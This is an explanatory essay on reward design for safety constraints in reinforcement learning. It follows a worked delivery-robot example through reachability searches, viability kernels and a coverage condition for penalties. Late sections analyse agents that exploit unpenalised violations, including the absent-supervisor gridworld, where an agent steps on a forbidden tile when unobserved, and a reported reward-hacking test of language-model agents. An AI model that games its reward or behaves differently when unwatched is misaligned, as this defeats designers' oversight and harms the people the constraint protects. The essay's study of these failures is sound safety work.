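# Can a reward function enforce a safety constraint, and which histories must it cover?

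## Policies, histories and what it means to enforce a constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's designer chooses the reward function, which is the rule that produces these numbers. Most designers also want certain things never to happen. For example, a warehouse robot should move parcels without running into anyone. Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the unwanted thing happens. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that engineers mostly treat this penalty as a heuristic, without knowing under what conditions it makes the agent safe.

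A designer whose only tool is the reward function can sometimes make a reward-maximising agent keep a safety constraint. A penalty lowers the expected reward of an unsafe action. Whether it lowers it enough to deter the agent depends on which outcomes the agent can bring about, how probable they are, and how much reward the safe alternatives offer. If the designer is wrong about any of these, the reward function may look safe but fail to enforce the constraint.

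*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes Alice, who wants something done, and Bob, a learning agent who does whatever maximises the reward Alice writes down. The paper separates what Alice wants from the reward she uses to convey it. This is useful for safety because Alice can first state her constraint exactly, without mentioning reward, and then ask whether some reward function would get Bob to respect it.

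### A delivery robot with three routes

A robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a desk, and there are three routes. The first is a corridor where people work. In the designer's model, one corridor trip in ten ends with the robot hitting a person, two in ten end with a shelf on the floor, and the other seven end without either accident. The parcel arrives in every case, so every corridor trip earns a task reward (the reward for the job itself, before any penalty) of 10. The second route is longer and slower but never has an accident, and it earns 6. The third goes over the roof, behind a door. It would earn 12 if the door were open, but in the designer's model the door is locked, and a robot that tries it delivers nothing and earns 0.

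The constraint forbids hitting a person, knocking over a shelf and using the roof.

| Route | Outcome | Probability in the model | Task reward | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Delivers, hits a person | 0.1 | 10 | Violated |
| Corridor | Delivers, knocks over a shelf | 0.2 | 10 | Violated |
| Corridor | Delivers cleanly | 0.7 | 10 | Kept |
| Long way | Delivers cleanly | 1 | 6 | Kept |
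| Roof | Door locked, no delivery | 1 | 0 | Kept |
| Roof | Door open, delivers | 0 | 12 | Violated |

The task reward pays for parcels and nothing else, so a clean corridor trip and one that injures somebody earn the same.

### Histories, policies and expected return

A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One corridor trip gives the history "at the depot; take the corridor; parcel delivered, person hit". When the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, papers usually refer to states instead of observations. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given the history so far. "Always take the corridor" is a policy, and so are "toss a coin between the corridor and the long way" and "take the corridor until a shelf falls, then never again". An environment model gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so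 far and the action taken.

Put a policy and an environment model together and every history gets a probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write it as a product in which the two take turns. With e for the environment, π for the policy, o for observations and a for actions:

P(history) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

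The coin-tossing robot starts at the depot with probability 1, picks the corridor with probability 0.5, and then hits a person with probability 0.1, so this history has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The product is zero if the policy never picks one of the history's actions or the environment never produces one of its observations. The designer can influence only the policy's factors, and only through the reward. A history is reachable if at least one policy gives it positive probability. In the designer's model, a trip over the roof is unreachable because an open door has probability 0 whatever the robot does.

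Much of the literature works with a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The probability of a history is still a product of the same form, but the environment's factors no longer depend on the whole earlier history. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses this product but calls a history a run.

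The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 3.5, and late penalties shrink in the same way. The expected return of a policy is the average return over all the histories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Each trip in the delivery example gives one reward at one moment, so discounting doesn't affect it.

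Without a penalty, the corridor has an expected return of 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10, the long way has 6, and trying the roof door has 0. Tossing a coin between the corridor and the long way gives 8, and any other mixture also gives less than 10. The only optimal policy is therefore to take the corridor every time, which violates the constraint on three trips in ten.

The usual justification for putting everything into one number is the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to 2004. Researchers dispute the hypothesis, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Bowling and colleagues worked out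 which preferences over histories fit it. The preferences must obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four classical axioms for choice under uncertainty, plus a fifth about how preferences carry over time, which allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. One of the classical four, continuity, conflicts with absolute prohibitions. Suppose a designer prefers a quick clean delivery to a slow clean one, and prefers both to an injured person. Continuity requires some gamble between the quick delivery and the injury to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. A designer who would refuse every such gamble, however unlikely the injury, breaks the axiom, and no reward function represents that designer's preferences across all possible gambles. But the reward function only has to rank correctly the choices that a robot's particular building offers, such as whether to take the corridor with its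 one chance in ten of hitting somebody.

### The constraint as a set of bad histories

A constraint of the form "never do X" divides histories into those in which X has happened, which we call bad, and those in which it hasn't. Every continuation of a bad history is also bad. For example, if the robot knocks over a shelf and then stands it up again, the history still contains the violation.

This distinction comes from work on computer programs that run several processes at once. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise the informal notion of a safety property, a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens while a program runs. Under its definition, any infinite run that breaks the requirement has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. The violation must therefore happen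 at an identifiable point, but the bad thing can otherwise be anything. One of the 1985 examples is first come, first served, where serving a request is a violation only if an earlier request is still waiting, so whether an act is bad can depend on the past as well as the present state.

Some requirements can't be broken by any finite history. "The parcel eventually arrives" is one, because the parcel might always come later. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of requirement a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because "arrives within twenty steps" is permanently broken if the parcel hasn't come by then. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "deliver eventually and hurt nobody", the safety property is "hurt nobody", and only that part yields bad histories.

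The identifiable moment matters in practice because a penalty has to be applied at a particular time. A follow-up paper, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986), covers the large class of safety properties that a certain kind of finite-state machine can describe. It shows that for each of these properties there is a machine that reads the states of a run one at a time and, if the run breaks the property, gets stuck after finitely many states. A designer could apply the penalty at that point.

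A policy is safe if it produces bad histories with probability zero. Checking finite histories is enough, even for a robot that runs forever, because every violation shows up in some finite history. With finitely many observations and actions, the finite histories can be put in a list, and a policy is safe exactly when each bad history on the list individually has probability zero. In the delivery example, taking the long way is safe. Rattling the locked door is also safe, though it achieves little.

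### Never, rarely, and on average

People can mean quite different things when they say an agent must be safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint. Three differences among them matter most for a reward function.

- **Zero probability of violation.** No bad history may have any chance of occurring. The robot must stay out of the corridor.
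- **A probability of violation below a limit.** With a limit of 0.1, the robot may take the corridor on a random third of its trips, since a third of 0.3 is 0.1. It then averages about 7.3 in task reward, which is better than 6.
- **An expected cost below a limit.** The designer gives each violation a cost, say 5 for a person and 1 for a shelf, and caps the average. The corridor costs 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 per trip on average, so a cap of 0.1 allows it on one trip in seven.

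The last two measures agree when a trip can contain at most one violation and every violation counts as 1, but they can differ when several violations occur together. Suppose the robot knocks over one shelf with probability 0.2 in one aisle, and a row of five with probability 0.04 in another. Both aisles average 0.2 fallen shelves per trip, but trips in which something falls are five times as common in the first. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A cap on the expected number therefore also caps the probability, but a cap on the probability doesn't limit how bad an unsafe trip can be.

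The distinction matters in robotics. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe that robotics requirements often limit the chance of a collision during an episode, which is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost. The earlier version of their training method could handle only limits on expected cumulative cost. They extended it to handle both kinds of limit and used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

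*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains average cost and states explicitly that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most" the limit. It also offers a guarantee that holds "with high probability" over the randomness of learning. Under that guarantee, every policy selected for execution keeps its average cost under the limit, though any single trajectory can still exceed it.

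All these differences vanish when the limit is exactly zero. Costs are never negative, so the average cost is zero exactly when histories with a positive cost have zero probability, which means the probability of violation is zero. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises expected task reward while keeping the expectations of other quantities within limits. A "never" constraint, such as the delivery constraint, is the special case with a limit of zero. Massiani and colleagues single out this case because penalties behave much better in it than they do with a positive limit.

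### Some optimal policy, or every one

Now suppose the designer adds a penalty for violations that lowers the corridor's expected return from 10 to exactly 6. The long way, which never violates the constraint, still has an expected return of 6. Both routes are now optimal, and so is any random choice between them. Does the reward function enforce the constraint?

A reward function doesn't enforce a constraint merely because some optimal policy complies with it. A reward function that is 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the safe ones, so by that standard it would enforce every constraint that can be satisfied. Strong duality in constrained MDPs has the same weakness. It guarantees a penalty for which at least one policy is optimal both for the penalised reward and for the original constrained problem. Massiani and colleagues show how little this guarantee may ensure when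 the constraint allows a small positive risk. In their two-action example, the one penalty that duality provides makes the agent indifferent between the safe action and the unsafe one, so always failing is as optimal as never failing. The designer can't choose which optimal policy the learning algorithm returns.

We should therefore say that a reward function enforces a constraint if every policy that maximises expected reward satisfies it. In the delivery example, given the designer's model, any penalty that brings the corridor's expected return strictly below 6 is enough. Alur and colleagues apply the same standard, accepting a translation from a specification into rewards only if every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the specification. Massiani and colleagues share this standard and also require every optimal policy to be the best of the safe ones at the original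 task. This further requirement matters because a reward function can enforce a constraint without getting the work done. For example, a reward function that gave a reward of 1 for trying the locked door and 0 for anything else would enforce the delivery constraint without getting any parcels delivered.

A reward function can enforce a constraint without making every safe policy optimal. The main criterion in Abel, Dabney and colleagues is stricter. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and the reward function must make all of them optimal and all others worse. If the list contained every safe policy, the robot would have to be indifferent between the long way and the locked door. They also consider a looser criterion, under which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. With the same list, even this criterion would require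 the designer to make the corridor worth less than 0, the value of the locked door, although any value below 6 is enough to keep an optimal robot out of it.

Trained agents are seldom exactly optimal, so a more cautious designer might want every *nearly* optimal policy to comply as well. The worry is sound. If the penalty lowers the corridor's return to 5.9, the constraint is enforced, but a robot that always takes the corridor falls only 0.1 short of the best possible return while violating the constraint on three trips in ten. If a heavier penalty lowers the corridor's return to −4, a policy within 0.1 of the optimum can take the corridor on at most one trip in a hundred, and so violates the constraint on at most three trips in a thousand.

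But no penalty, however large, makes every policy within 0.1 of optimal avoid the corridor, because a robot can randomise, and a small enough chance of taking the corridor lowers its expected return by less than 0.1. The same argument applies to any reward function with bounded returns and any environment where a violation is reachable, because a policy that follows a violating policy with small enough probability and an optimal one otherwise is still nearly optimal. For a "never" constraint, then, no such reward function can make every nearly optimal policy comply, unless the designer rules out randomised policies or accepts a small probability of violation. The problem is worse when the designer doesn't know the environment's probabilities. For that case, Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of safety specifications into discounted rewards is robust in their sense, which requires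 policies that are nearly optimal for the rewards to be nearly optimal for the specification.

That leaves "every optimal policy" as the strictest standard a reward function can meet for a constraint of the form "never". Whether a reward function meets it depends on the environment model, because the model's probabilities help determine which policies are optimal. A reward function that keeps the robot out of the corridor in one building may send it down the corridor in another, where the long way is blocked or people seldom walk. Similarly, a reward function that doesn't mention the roof can enforce the delivery constraint only because the door is locked.

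## Finding the histories that can occur

A penalty can deter the robot only from things it could do, so before placing penalties the designer needs to know which histories are reachable. The designer can work this out from the environment model, without using the reward function or the constraint.

### Searching forward from the start

The search starts with each first observation that has positive probability. It extends each one by every action the agent could take, extends each result by every observation that could follow with positive probability, and then repeats these two steps. In the delivery example, the search starts at the depot. The corridor leads to three outcomes, the long way to one, and the roof only to the locked door. There are therefore five reachable one-trip histories, and two of them are bad.

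The search includes any outcome with a nonzero probability, even an accident with a one in ten million chance. A history's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's outcomes, so it is zero only if one of those probabilities is zero. Some policy always picks the history's actions with certainty, so a history is unreachable only if one of the environment's outcomes in it has probability zero.

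This means the search takes little computation. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues), a tutorial on checking probabilistic models by computer, explains that a graph search can replace numerical calculation because it only needs the list of possible transitions. PRISM, a program for such checks, first finds the states where the probability of an event is exactly 0 or 1, then calculates the remaining probabilities. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2009) notes that answers found this way are also more robust than numerical answers to errors in the transition probabilities. If the true chance of hitting somebody in the corridor is 0.03 instead of 0.1, the same five histories are reachable. But the list is wrong if the roof door sometimes opens, because that adds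 a possible transition.

The list covers every history that any policy can produce, so it is usually longer than the list for a single policy. A robot that always takes the long way produces only one of the five histories. In a less obvious example from the tutorial, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which sometimes sends it back to the start, or by a risky one, which fails half the time and forces a reset. One policy uses the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on its first attempt and the safe procedure on every later attempt. It fails on the first attempt with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it never fails twice. Histories with two failures still belong on the list, because a policy that keeps choosing the risky procedure can produce them.

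A learning algorithm may encounter even fewer histories, since it usually learns from those its current policy produces. *RLVP* (2026) describes an attempt to give a language model partial credit for software repairs, based on the fraction of hidden tests each repair passed. A model with 30 billion parameters earned no credit in 156 attempts, so the training algorithm had no partial credit to learn from, even though correct repairs existed. Similarly, a robot that never enters the corridor during training can't learn from the penalty for an accident there. This can prevent the policy from learning the constraint, but it doesn't affect whether the reward function enforces it.

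### States in place of histories

Each of the robot's trips has five possible histories, so ten trips have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, and twenty have about 95 trillion. These are too many to list, but histories can share a single state if they have the same possible futures and the constraint applies to them in the same way. For the delivery constraint, the two states "no violation so far" and "violation" are enough at the depot, and the same five outcomes can follow from either.

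*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an exact rule for this grouping. Two histories belong together if they end in the same environment state and the designer would rank all possible continuations the same way after both. This rule can produce infinitely many groups, even when the environment has finitely many states, but many safety constraints need far fewer. If a finite-state machine of the kind Alpern and Schneider studied can recognise violations, the designer can pair each environment state with each machine state. With a thousand environment states and three machine states, the search has to visit at most three thousand pairs, each only once.

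Searching states instead of histories is enough to determine whether the agent can reach a given set of states. Forejt and colleagues use the fact that the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching such a set are always achieved by deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. The benchmark models in their tutorial have between 166,000 and 1.9 million states.

When even the states are too many, the designer can merge them into coarser ones. For example, "somebody is in the corridor" could replace every possible arrangement of people. The merged state should allow every outcome that any of its members allows. The model may then include some impossible histories, such as the robot instantly hitting a person at the far end, but it won't omit any possible ones. For parts of a system that are unknown or too complex to model, the tutorial similarly recommends including the possible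 behaviours as open choices, without assigning them probabilities.

### Reward on an unreachable history changes nothing

Let r(h) be the reward the agent receives at the end of history h, after any discounting. The expected return of a policy π is then a sum over all finite histories:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h under π) · r(h)

If h is unreachable, P(h under π) is 0 for every policy π, so h contributes 0 · r(h) = 0 to every policy's expected return for any finite r(h). Changing r(h) to another finite number therefore doesn't change any policy's expected return, and the optimal policies stay the same.

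Suppose the designer subtracts a million from the reward for every trip over the roof. In the model, trying the door is worth 1 × 0 + 0 × (12 − 1,000,000) = 0, the same as without the penalty.

The same fact limits what data can reveal about a reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that even unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories do not constrain the reward on unreachable transitions at all. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves, for a setting that includes continuous states and actions, that the data do not determine rewards on events of probability zero.

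A penalty still matters on a history that an optimal policy merely avoids. Suppose a penalty has brought the corridor's expected return below 6. An optimal robot now takes the long way and never incurs the penalty, but without it the corridor would be worth 10 again and the robot would go back. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, rewards can vary a great deal in states that an optimal policy could reach but doesn't, as long as going there doesn't become worthwhile. A penalty has no effect only if its history has probability zero under every policy.

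### Demands about states the agent never enters

Some demands concern only what an agent would do in unreachable situations, and no reward function can express them. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. The agent starts in the left state and never gets to the right one. The designer accepts only the policy that takes the second action on the left and the first action on the right. A policy that takes the second action in both states is unacceptable, but it produces exactly the same histories, so the two policies have the same expected return under every reward function. (The paper's other main counterexample has a different cause, which lies in the limits of one-step rewards.)

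In the paper, every policy's return is measured from the start state. The two policies could have different returns from the right-hand state, but the agent never reaches that state.

Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" type of counterexample and reject the demand itself. They hold that goals are preferences about histories, so a designer should prefer one policy to another in a given environment only because of the histories the two produce, and policies with the same distribution over histories must rank equally. Pitis had earlier proposed a similar axiom, the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions". *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) classifies Bowling and colleagues' assumption as a semantic axiom, separate from their axioms about the structure of preferences.

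The reply works well for constraints of the form "never do X", as long as the model is right. Such a constraint rules out a policy only if it produces bad histories, so two policies that produce the same histories are either both safe or both unsafe. The steady-state problem therefore can't arise.

It works less well if the model may be wrong, because the distribution over histories depends on the environment. Suppose the designer has penalised corridor accidents heavily enough to keep the robot out, but has put no penalty on the roof because the door is locked in the model. Two policies both take the long way whenever the door is locked. If the robot sees that the door is open, the first policy still takes the long way, while the second goes over the roof. In the model these policies produce identical histories and each earns 6 per trip. In the real building, somebody props the door open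 one day in a hundred. The second policy then earns 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 12 = 6.06 per trip, more than the first, and violates the constraint on one trip in a hundred.

One defense of Bowling and colleagues is that the model should have included the open door. If it had, even with a tiny probability, the two policies would have had different distributions over histories, and a penalty on roof trips could have separated them. This works for possibilities the designer has thought of, but not for the others, so the designer has a sensible reason to care how the robot would behave in situations the model rules out. If the robot trains only with the door locked, its reward doesn't favor either policy, and which one it learns depends on accidents of the learning algorithm.

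A designer who is unsure which of several models is right can search each one and combine the lists of reachable histories. Finding one reward function that suits all the models may be harder. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a function, if one exists, for any finite set of environments with the same states and actions. They also prove that sometimes none exists, even though each environment taken separately has a reward function that expresses the designer's task.

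Rewards learned from data are even more fragile. Skalse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees such a reward will work in a new environment with very different reachable states. They also show that a smaller change, in the probabilities of an action's outcomes, can be enough to make it fail. Many kinds of data determine at most the average reward of each action over the outcomes that follow it in the training environment. Several reward functions can have the same average but assign different rewards to the individual outcomes. Under the new probabilities, the learned reward can therefore give the action any average value.

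### Searching backward from failure

The forward search shows which violations can happen, but not when the agent can no longer prevent them. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues warn that avoiding failure states at each step isn't enough, because an agent can do that until it reaches a state where every choice leads to failure.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever. When chance plays a part, the policy must avoid failure with probability one. Forejt and colleagues' tutorial contains a procedure that computes the kernel if its target is the set of failure states:

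1. Start a set of lost states with the failure states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The states outside the set form the viability kernel.

For example, suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a person standing still in the corridor. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. At each step it either holds its speed or brakes, which lowers its speed by 1, and then moves forward by its new speed. It hits the person if the gap between them shrinks to 0.

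The first round adds the states in which the robot collides immediately even if it brakes. At speed 3, the robot still travels 2 metres while braking, so it collides if the gap is 1 or 2 metres. At speed 2, it travels 1 metre while braking, so it collides if the gap is 1 metre. The second round adds speed 3 with a gap of 3 metres. Holding speed there causes an immediate collision, and braking leaves the robot 1 metre away at speed 2, a state added in the first round. A third round adds nothing.

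| Speed | Gaps already lost | Smallest gap in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 metres | 4 metres |
| 2 | 1 metre | 2 metres |
| 1 | None | 1 metre |
| 0 | None | 1 metre |

A robot 3 metres from a person and moving at speed 3 can no longer avoid hitting them. A penalty at impact comes one or two steps after the last decision that could have prevented the collision. That decision may have come at 6 metres and speed 3, where braking keeps the robot in the kernel and holding speed takes it out. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call the state-action pairs that leave the kernel the critical set.

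Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) use a similar example in *A Learnable Safety Measure*. A spaceship hovers where gravity gets stronger closer to the ground, and the model has five states. In state 5 the ship has crashed, and in state 4 it is still flying but can't avoid a crash. States 1, 2 and 3 make up the kernel, but in state 3 only one action keeps the ship safe. The paper measures the room for error in each state by counting the actions that preserve viability.

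The procedure can also find the states from which failure can never happen, whatever the agent does. These are the states left out if one word in step 2 is changed, so that it adds every state in which *some* action has a possible outcome in the set. In the braking example, they are the states in which the robot has stopped, since it cannot speed up again. The designer needs no collision penalty for anything that happens after the robot stops.

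When outcomes are random, leaving the kernel doesn't always make failure certain. The procedure for finding the kernel requires safety under every outcome with positive probability, however unlikely. In one version of the task example in Forejt and colleagues' tutorial, the safe procedure fails with probability 0.1 and the system can't recover from failure. Both available procedures can now fail, so the start state lies outside the kernel, even though the best policy completes the task with probability 0.75. Reducing the 0.1 to one in a million would still leave the start state outside the kernel.

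Some researchers therefore use weaker versions. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, include a state if some policy starting there satisfies the constraints with at least a chosen probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets a finite horizon, and counts a state as unviable if failure within that horizon is unavoidable with high probability.

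### Listing too much or too little

Models are never perfect, so a forward search may list too many histories or too few. Listing too many mostly wastes effort, because the designer examines a history that can't happen and may give it a penalty, which changes no policy's value. Listing too few is worse, because a violation may go without a penalty. This happened with the propped-open door, where the robot went over the roof because that earned more reward and carried no penalty.

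The safe direction of error is reversed for the kernel, because the kernel lists the states the designer will trust. Leaving out a viable state makes the robot more cautious than necessary, but including a lost state means trusting the robot when it can't avoid failure.

The calculated set of viable states may be too large or too small, depending on the method. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies viability theory to ecosystems, describes both kinds of approximation. The states from which the system can satisfy its constraints for the next k steps form a set that contains the kernel and can only shrink as k grows, so stopping the backward search early may give a set that is too large. After one round of the braking example, a robot 3 metres away at speed 3 still looks viable. Any set of acceptable states in which the agent can always choose to remain lies inside the kernel, so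 it may be too small. For the robot, the states with speed 0 or 1 and a gap of at least 1 metre form such a set, because braking keeps it there. A robot restricted to those states would be slow, but it could always avoid hitting the person.

Including too many possibilities in the model can also cause errors in the backward search. Suppose a cautious designer adds a tiny chance of an accident on the long way, though that accident can't really happen. The forward list gains a harmless entry, but the backward search stops counting the long way as safe. The locked door is then the only safe option in the model, and the designer may wrongly conclude that no robot can deliver parcels without breaking the constraint.

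## Choosing which bad histories to penalise

The forward search lists the bad histories the agent can bring about. It is safest to penalise all of them, but sensors miss some violations and designers overlook others, so it helps to know which penalties keep the agent safe. A reward function can enforce a constraint even if it leaves some violations unpenalised, but the constraint may then fail after a small improvement to the robot.

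### The coverage condition

Suppose the task lasts a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many observations and actions, and at least one policy is safe. The designer subtracts penalties on bad histories and leaves all other rewards alone. Let V(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π, and let D(π) be its expected penalty:

D(π) = Σₕ P(h under π) · penalty(h), summed over the bad histories h

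The agent now maximises V(π) − D(π). A safe policy never produces a bad history, so its expected penalty is 0 and its value doesn't change. Let V_safe be the highest expected task reward of any safe policy, which is 6 in the delivery example. The penalties enforce the constraint exactly when

V(π) − D(π) < V_safe for every policy π that violates the constraint.

We call this the coverage condition. If it holds, the best safe policy scores higher than every violating policy, so every optimal policy is safe. If it fails, some violating policy scores at least V_safe, the highest score any safe policy achieves, so at least one optimal policy violates the constraint.

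When the condition holds, the optimal policies are also the safe policies that do the task best, which Massiani and colleagues further require. Penalising another bad history or raising an existing penalty can't undo the enforcement, because either change lowers the value only of policies that violate the constraint.

The condition covers infinitely many policies, since the agent can randomise, but the designer needs to check only the deterministic ones. Over a fixed number of steps, an agent that randomises at each step produces each history with the same probability as one that draws a complete deterministic policy at random before it starts. The value of a randomised policy is therefore a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies. If the randomised policy violates the constraint, at least one policy in the draw does too. Each violating policy scores less than V_safe and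 each safe one scores at most V_safe, so the average is below V_safe.

Even the deterministic policies may be too many to list, but the designer can use a quicker check. The designer works backward from the last step, calculating the best penalised return available from each situation and noting every action that achieves it. The designer then repeats the forward search from the start, following only the noted actions. The penalties enforce the constraint if and only if this search finds no bad history. If the designer groups histories into states, the work grows with the number of states and steps, not the number of policies.

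### When each policy has one outcome, and when it has several

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, a deterministic policy produces exactly one history, so the designer can check the coverage condition one history at a time. Every reachable bad history whose task reward is at least V_safe needs its own penalty, large enough to bring its total reward below V_safe. Penalties on other histories don't help, because a policy that produces this history never incurs them.

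Suppose the roof door is always open, so that going over the roof produces a single history, worth 12. Even if the designer penalised every corridor accident by a million, the robot would still use the roof unless the roof history itself carried a penalty of more than 6. A bad history worth only 4 needs no penalty, because the robot already prefers the long way.

A single penalty can still cover many histories that begin the same way. If the designer penalises the robot when it steps onto the roof, the penalty counts in every history that continues from there.

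In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) train a switch that decides at each step whether an untrusted controller or a safe backup steers a vehicle. They give every unsafe state the same large penalty, so they don't have to choose which violations to penalise. They leave the other rewards, which are never negative, unchanged. The penalty outweighs everything the vehicle could earn before and after the failure, so an unsafe run has a negative total and a safe run has a total of at least zero. They prove that if a safe policy exists, every optimal policy that chooses its action from the current state without randomising is safe. If the best achievable total is negative, no safe policy exists.

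The proof applies to optimal policies, which training may not find. In simulations of cars and aircraft, the trained switches stayed safe in all reported scenarios. They usually let the untrusted controller steer more of the time than the standard methods did. In two scenarios, however, a standard method let it steer more, so the policy that training found was safe but not optimal.

Random environments are different because one policy can lead to several outcomes. A robot that enters the corridor can't choose among a collision, a fallen shelf and a clean trip, so a penalty on any of these outcomes makes the corridor as a whole less attractive. Suppose the designer charges 25 for a fallen shelf and nothing for hitting a person. The corridor is then worth

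0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 25) + 0.7 × 10 = 5,

which is less than 6. The robot takes the long way and never hits anybody, although hitting somebody would cost it nothing. Tossing a coin between the two routes is worth 5.5, also less than 6.

If p is the penalty for hitting a person and s the penalty for a fallen shelf, the coverage condition in this example is

0.1p + 0.2s > 4.

The designer can meet the requirement by penalising only fallen shelves, only contact with people, or a mixture of the two. This helps when one kind of harm is hard to detect. For example, a fallen shelf sets off a sensor, but a robot brushing against someone's shoulder may go unrecorded.

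False alarms are different because they penalise good histories. Suppose a faulty sensor on the long way sometimes reports a fallen shelf, and these false reports reduce the robot's reward by an average of 2 per trip. The long way is now worth 4 and the corridor is still worth 5, so the robot goes back to the corridor.

### A robot that can see the shelf

Now the designer gives the robot a camera that shows, before each trip, whether the shelf is in the way. The shelf is in the way on two trips in ten, and on those trips a robot that enters the corridor always knocks it over. All the collisions with people happen on the other eight trips. The building hasn't changed, and the penalty is still 25 for knocking over the shelf and nothing for hitting a person.

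| Policy | Task reward | After the shelf penalty | Chance of hitting a person | Chance of felling the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long way | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the corridor | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Corridor only if the shelf is clear | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Corridor only if the shelf is in the way | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The best policy is to enter only when the shelf is clear, which earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The robot never incurs the penalty, but it hits somebody on one trip in ten, just as often as if it always used the corridor.

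Suppose the designer instead sets a penalty of 50 for hitting a person and none for knocking over the shelf. Without the camera, this enforces the whole constraint, because the expected reward for taking the corridor is only 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5. With the camera, the robot takes the corridor only when the shelf is in the way, because it never hits anybody on those trips. Its expected reward is then 6.8, and it knocks over the shelf every time it takes the corridor.

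With the camera, the coverage condition becomes two separate conditions, so raising one penalty can no longer make up for setting the other too low. The penalty for hitting a person must exceed 32 to stop the robot entering when the shelf is clear, and the penalty for hitting the shelf must exceed 4 to stop it entering when the shelf is in the way. Meeting both conditions also rules out the policy of always entering.

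If the camera instead showed exactly how each trip would turn out, each choice would have one known result, as in a deterministic environment. Penalties of just over 4 would be enough, but the designer would need one for each kind of accident. The robot would use the corridor on the seven clean trips in ten and earn 8.8 on average without violating the constraint. Better information can therefore allow smaller penalties but require the designer to penalise more violations.

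*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, includes a problem of the same form called the absent supervisor. A forbidden tile lies on the short route to a goal worth 50, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile subtracts 30 if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route in an unsupervised episode earns a visible reward of 47, but its true value to the designer is 17.

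If the agent couldn't see the supervisor, the average penalty for the tile would be 15, far more than the few steps the short route saves, so the same incomplete penalty would keep an optimal agent off the tile. Random inspections can work this way, provided the agent can't tell when one is coming.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in a text version of this environment. GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 28.09 but only 13.39 by the designer's measure. This gap isn't good evidence that the model exploited the supervisor's absence, because all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, and the prompts didn't describe the rewards. An agent that stepped on the tile in every episode would produce roughly the same gap of about 15.

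Besides information, changes in the robot's skills or surroundings can defeat partial coverage. The robot might learn to steer round shelves but not round people, or the building's owner might bolt most of the shelves to the wall. With a penalty of 25 on felling shelves alone, the robot prefers the corridor once its chance of felling one drops below 0.16, so making the shelves safer would send it back among the people.

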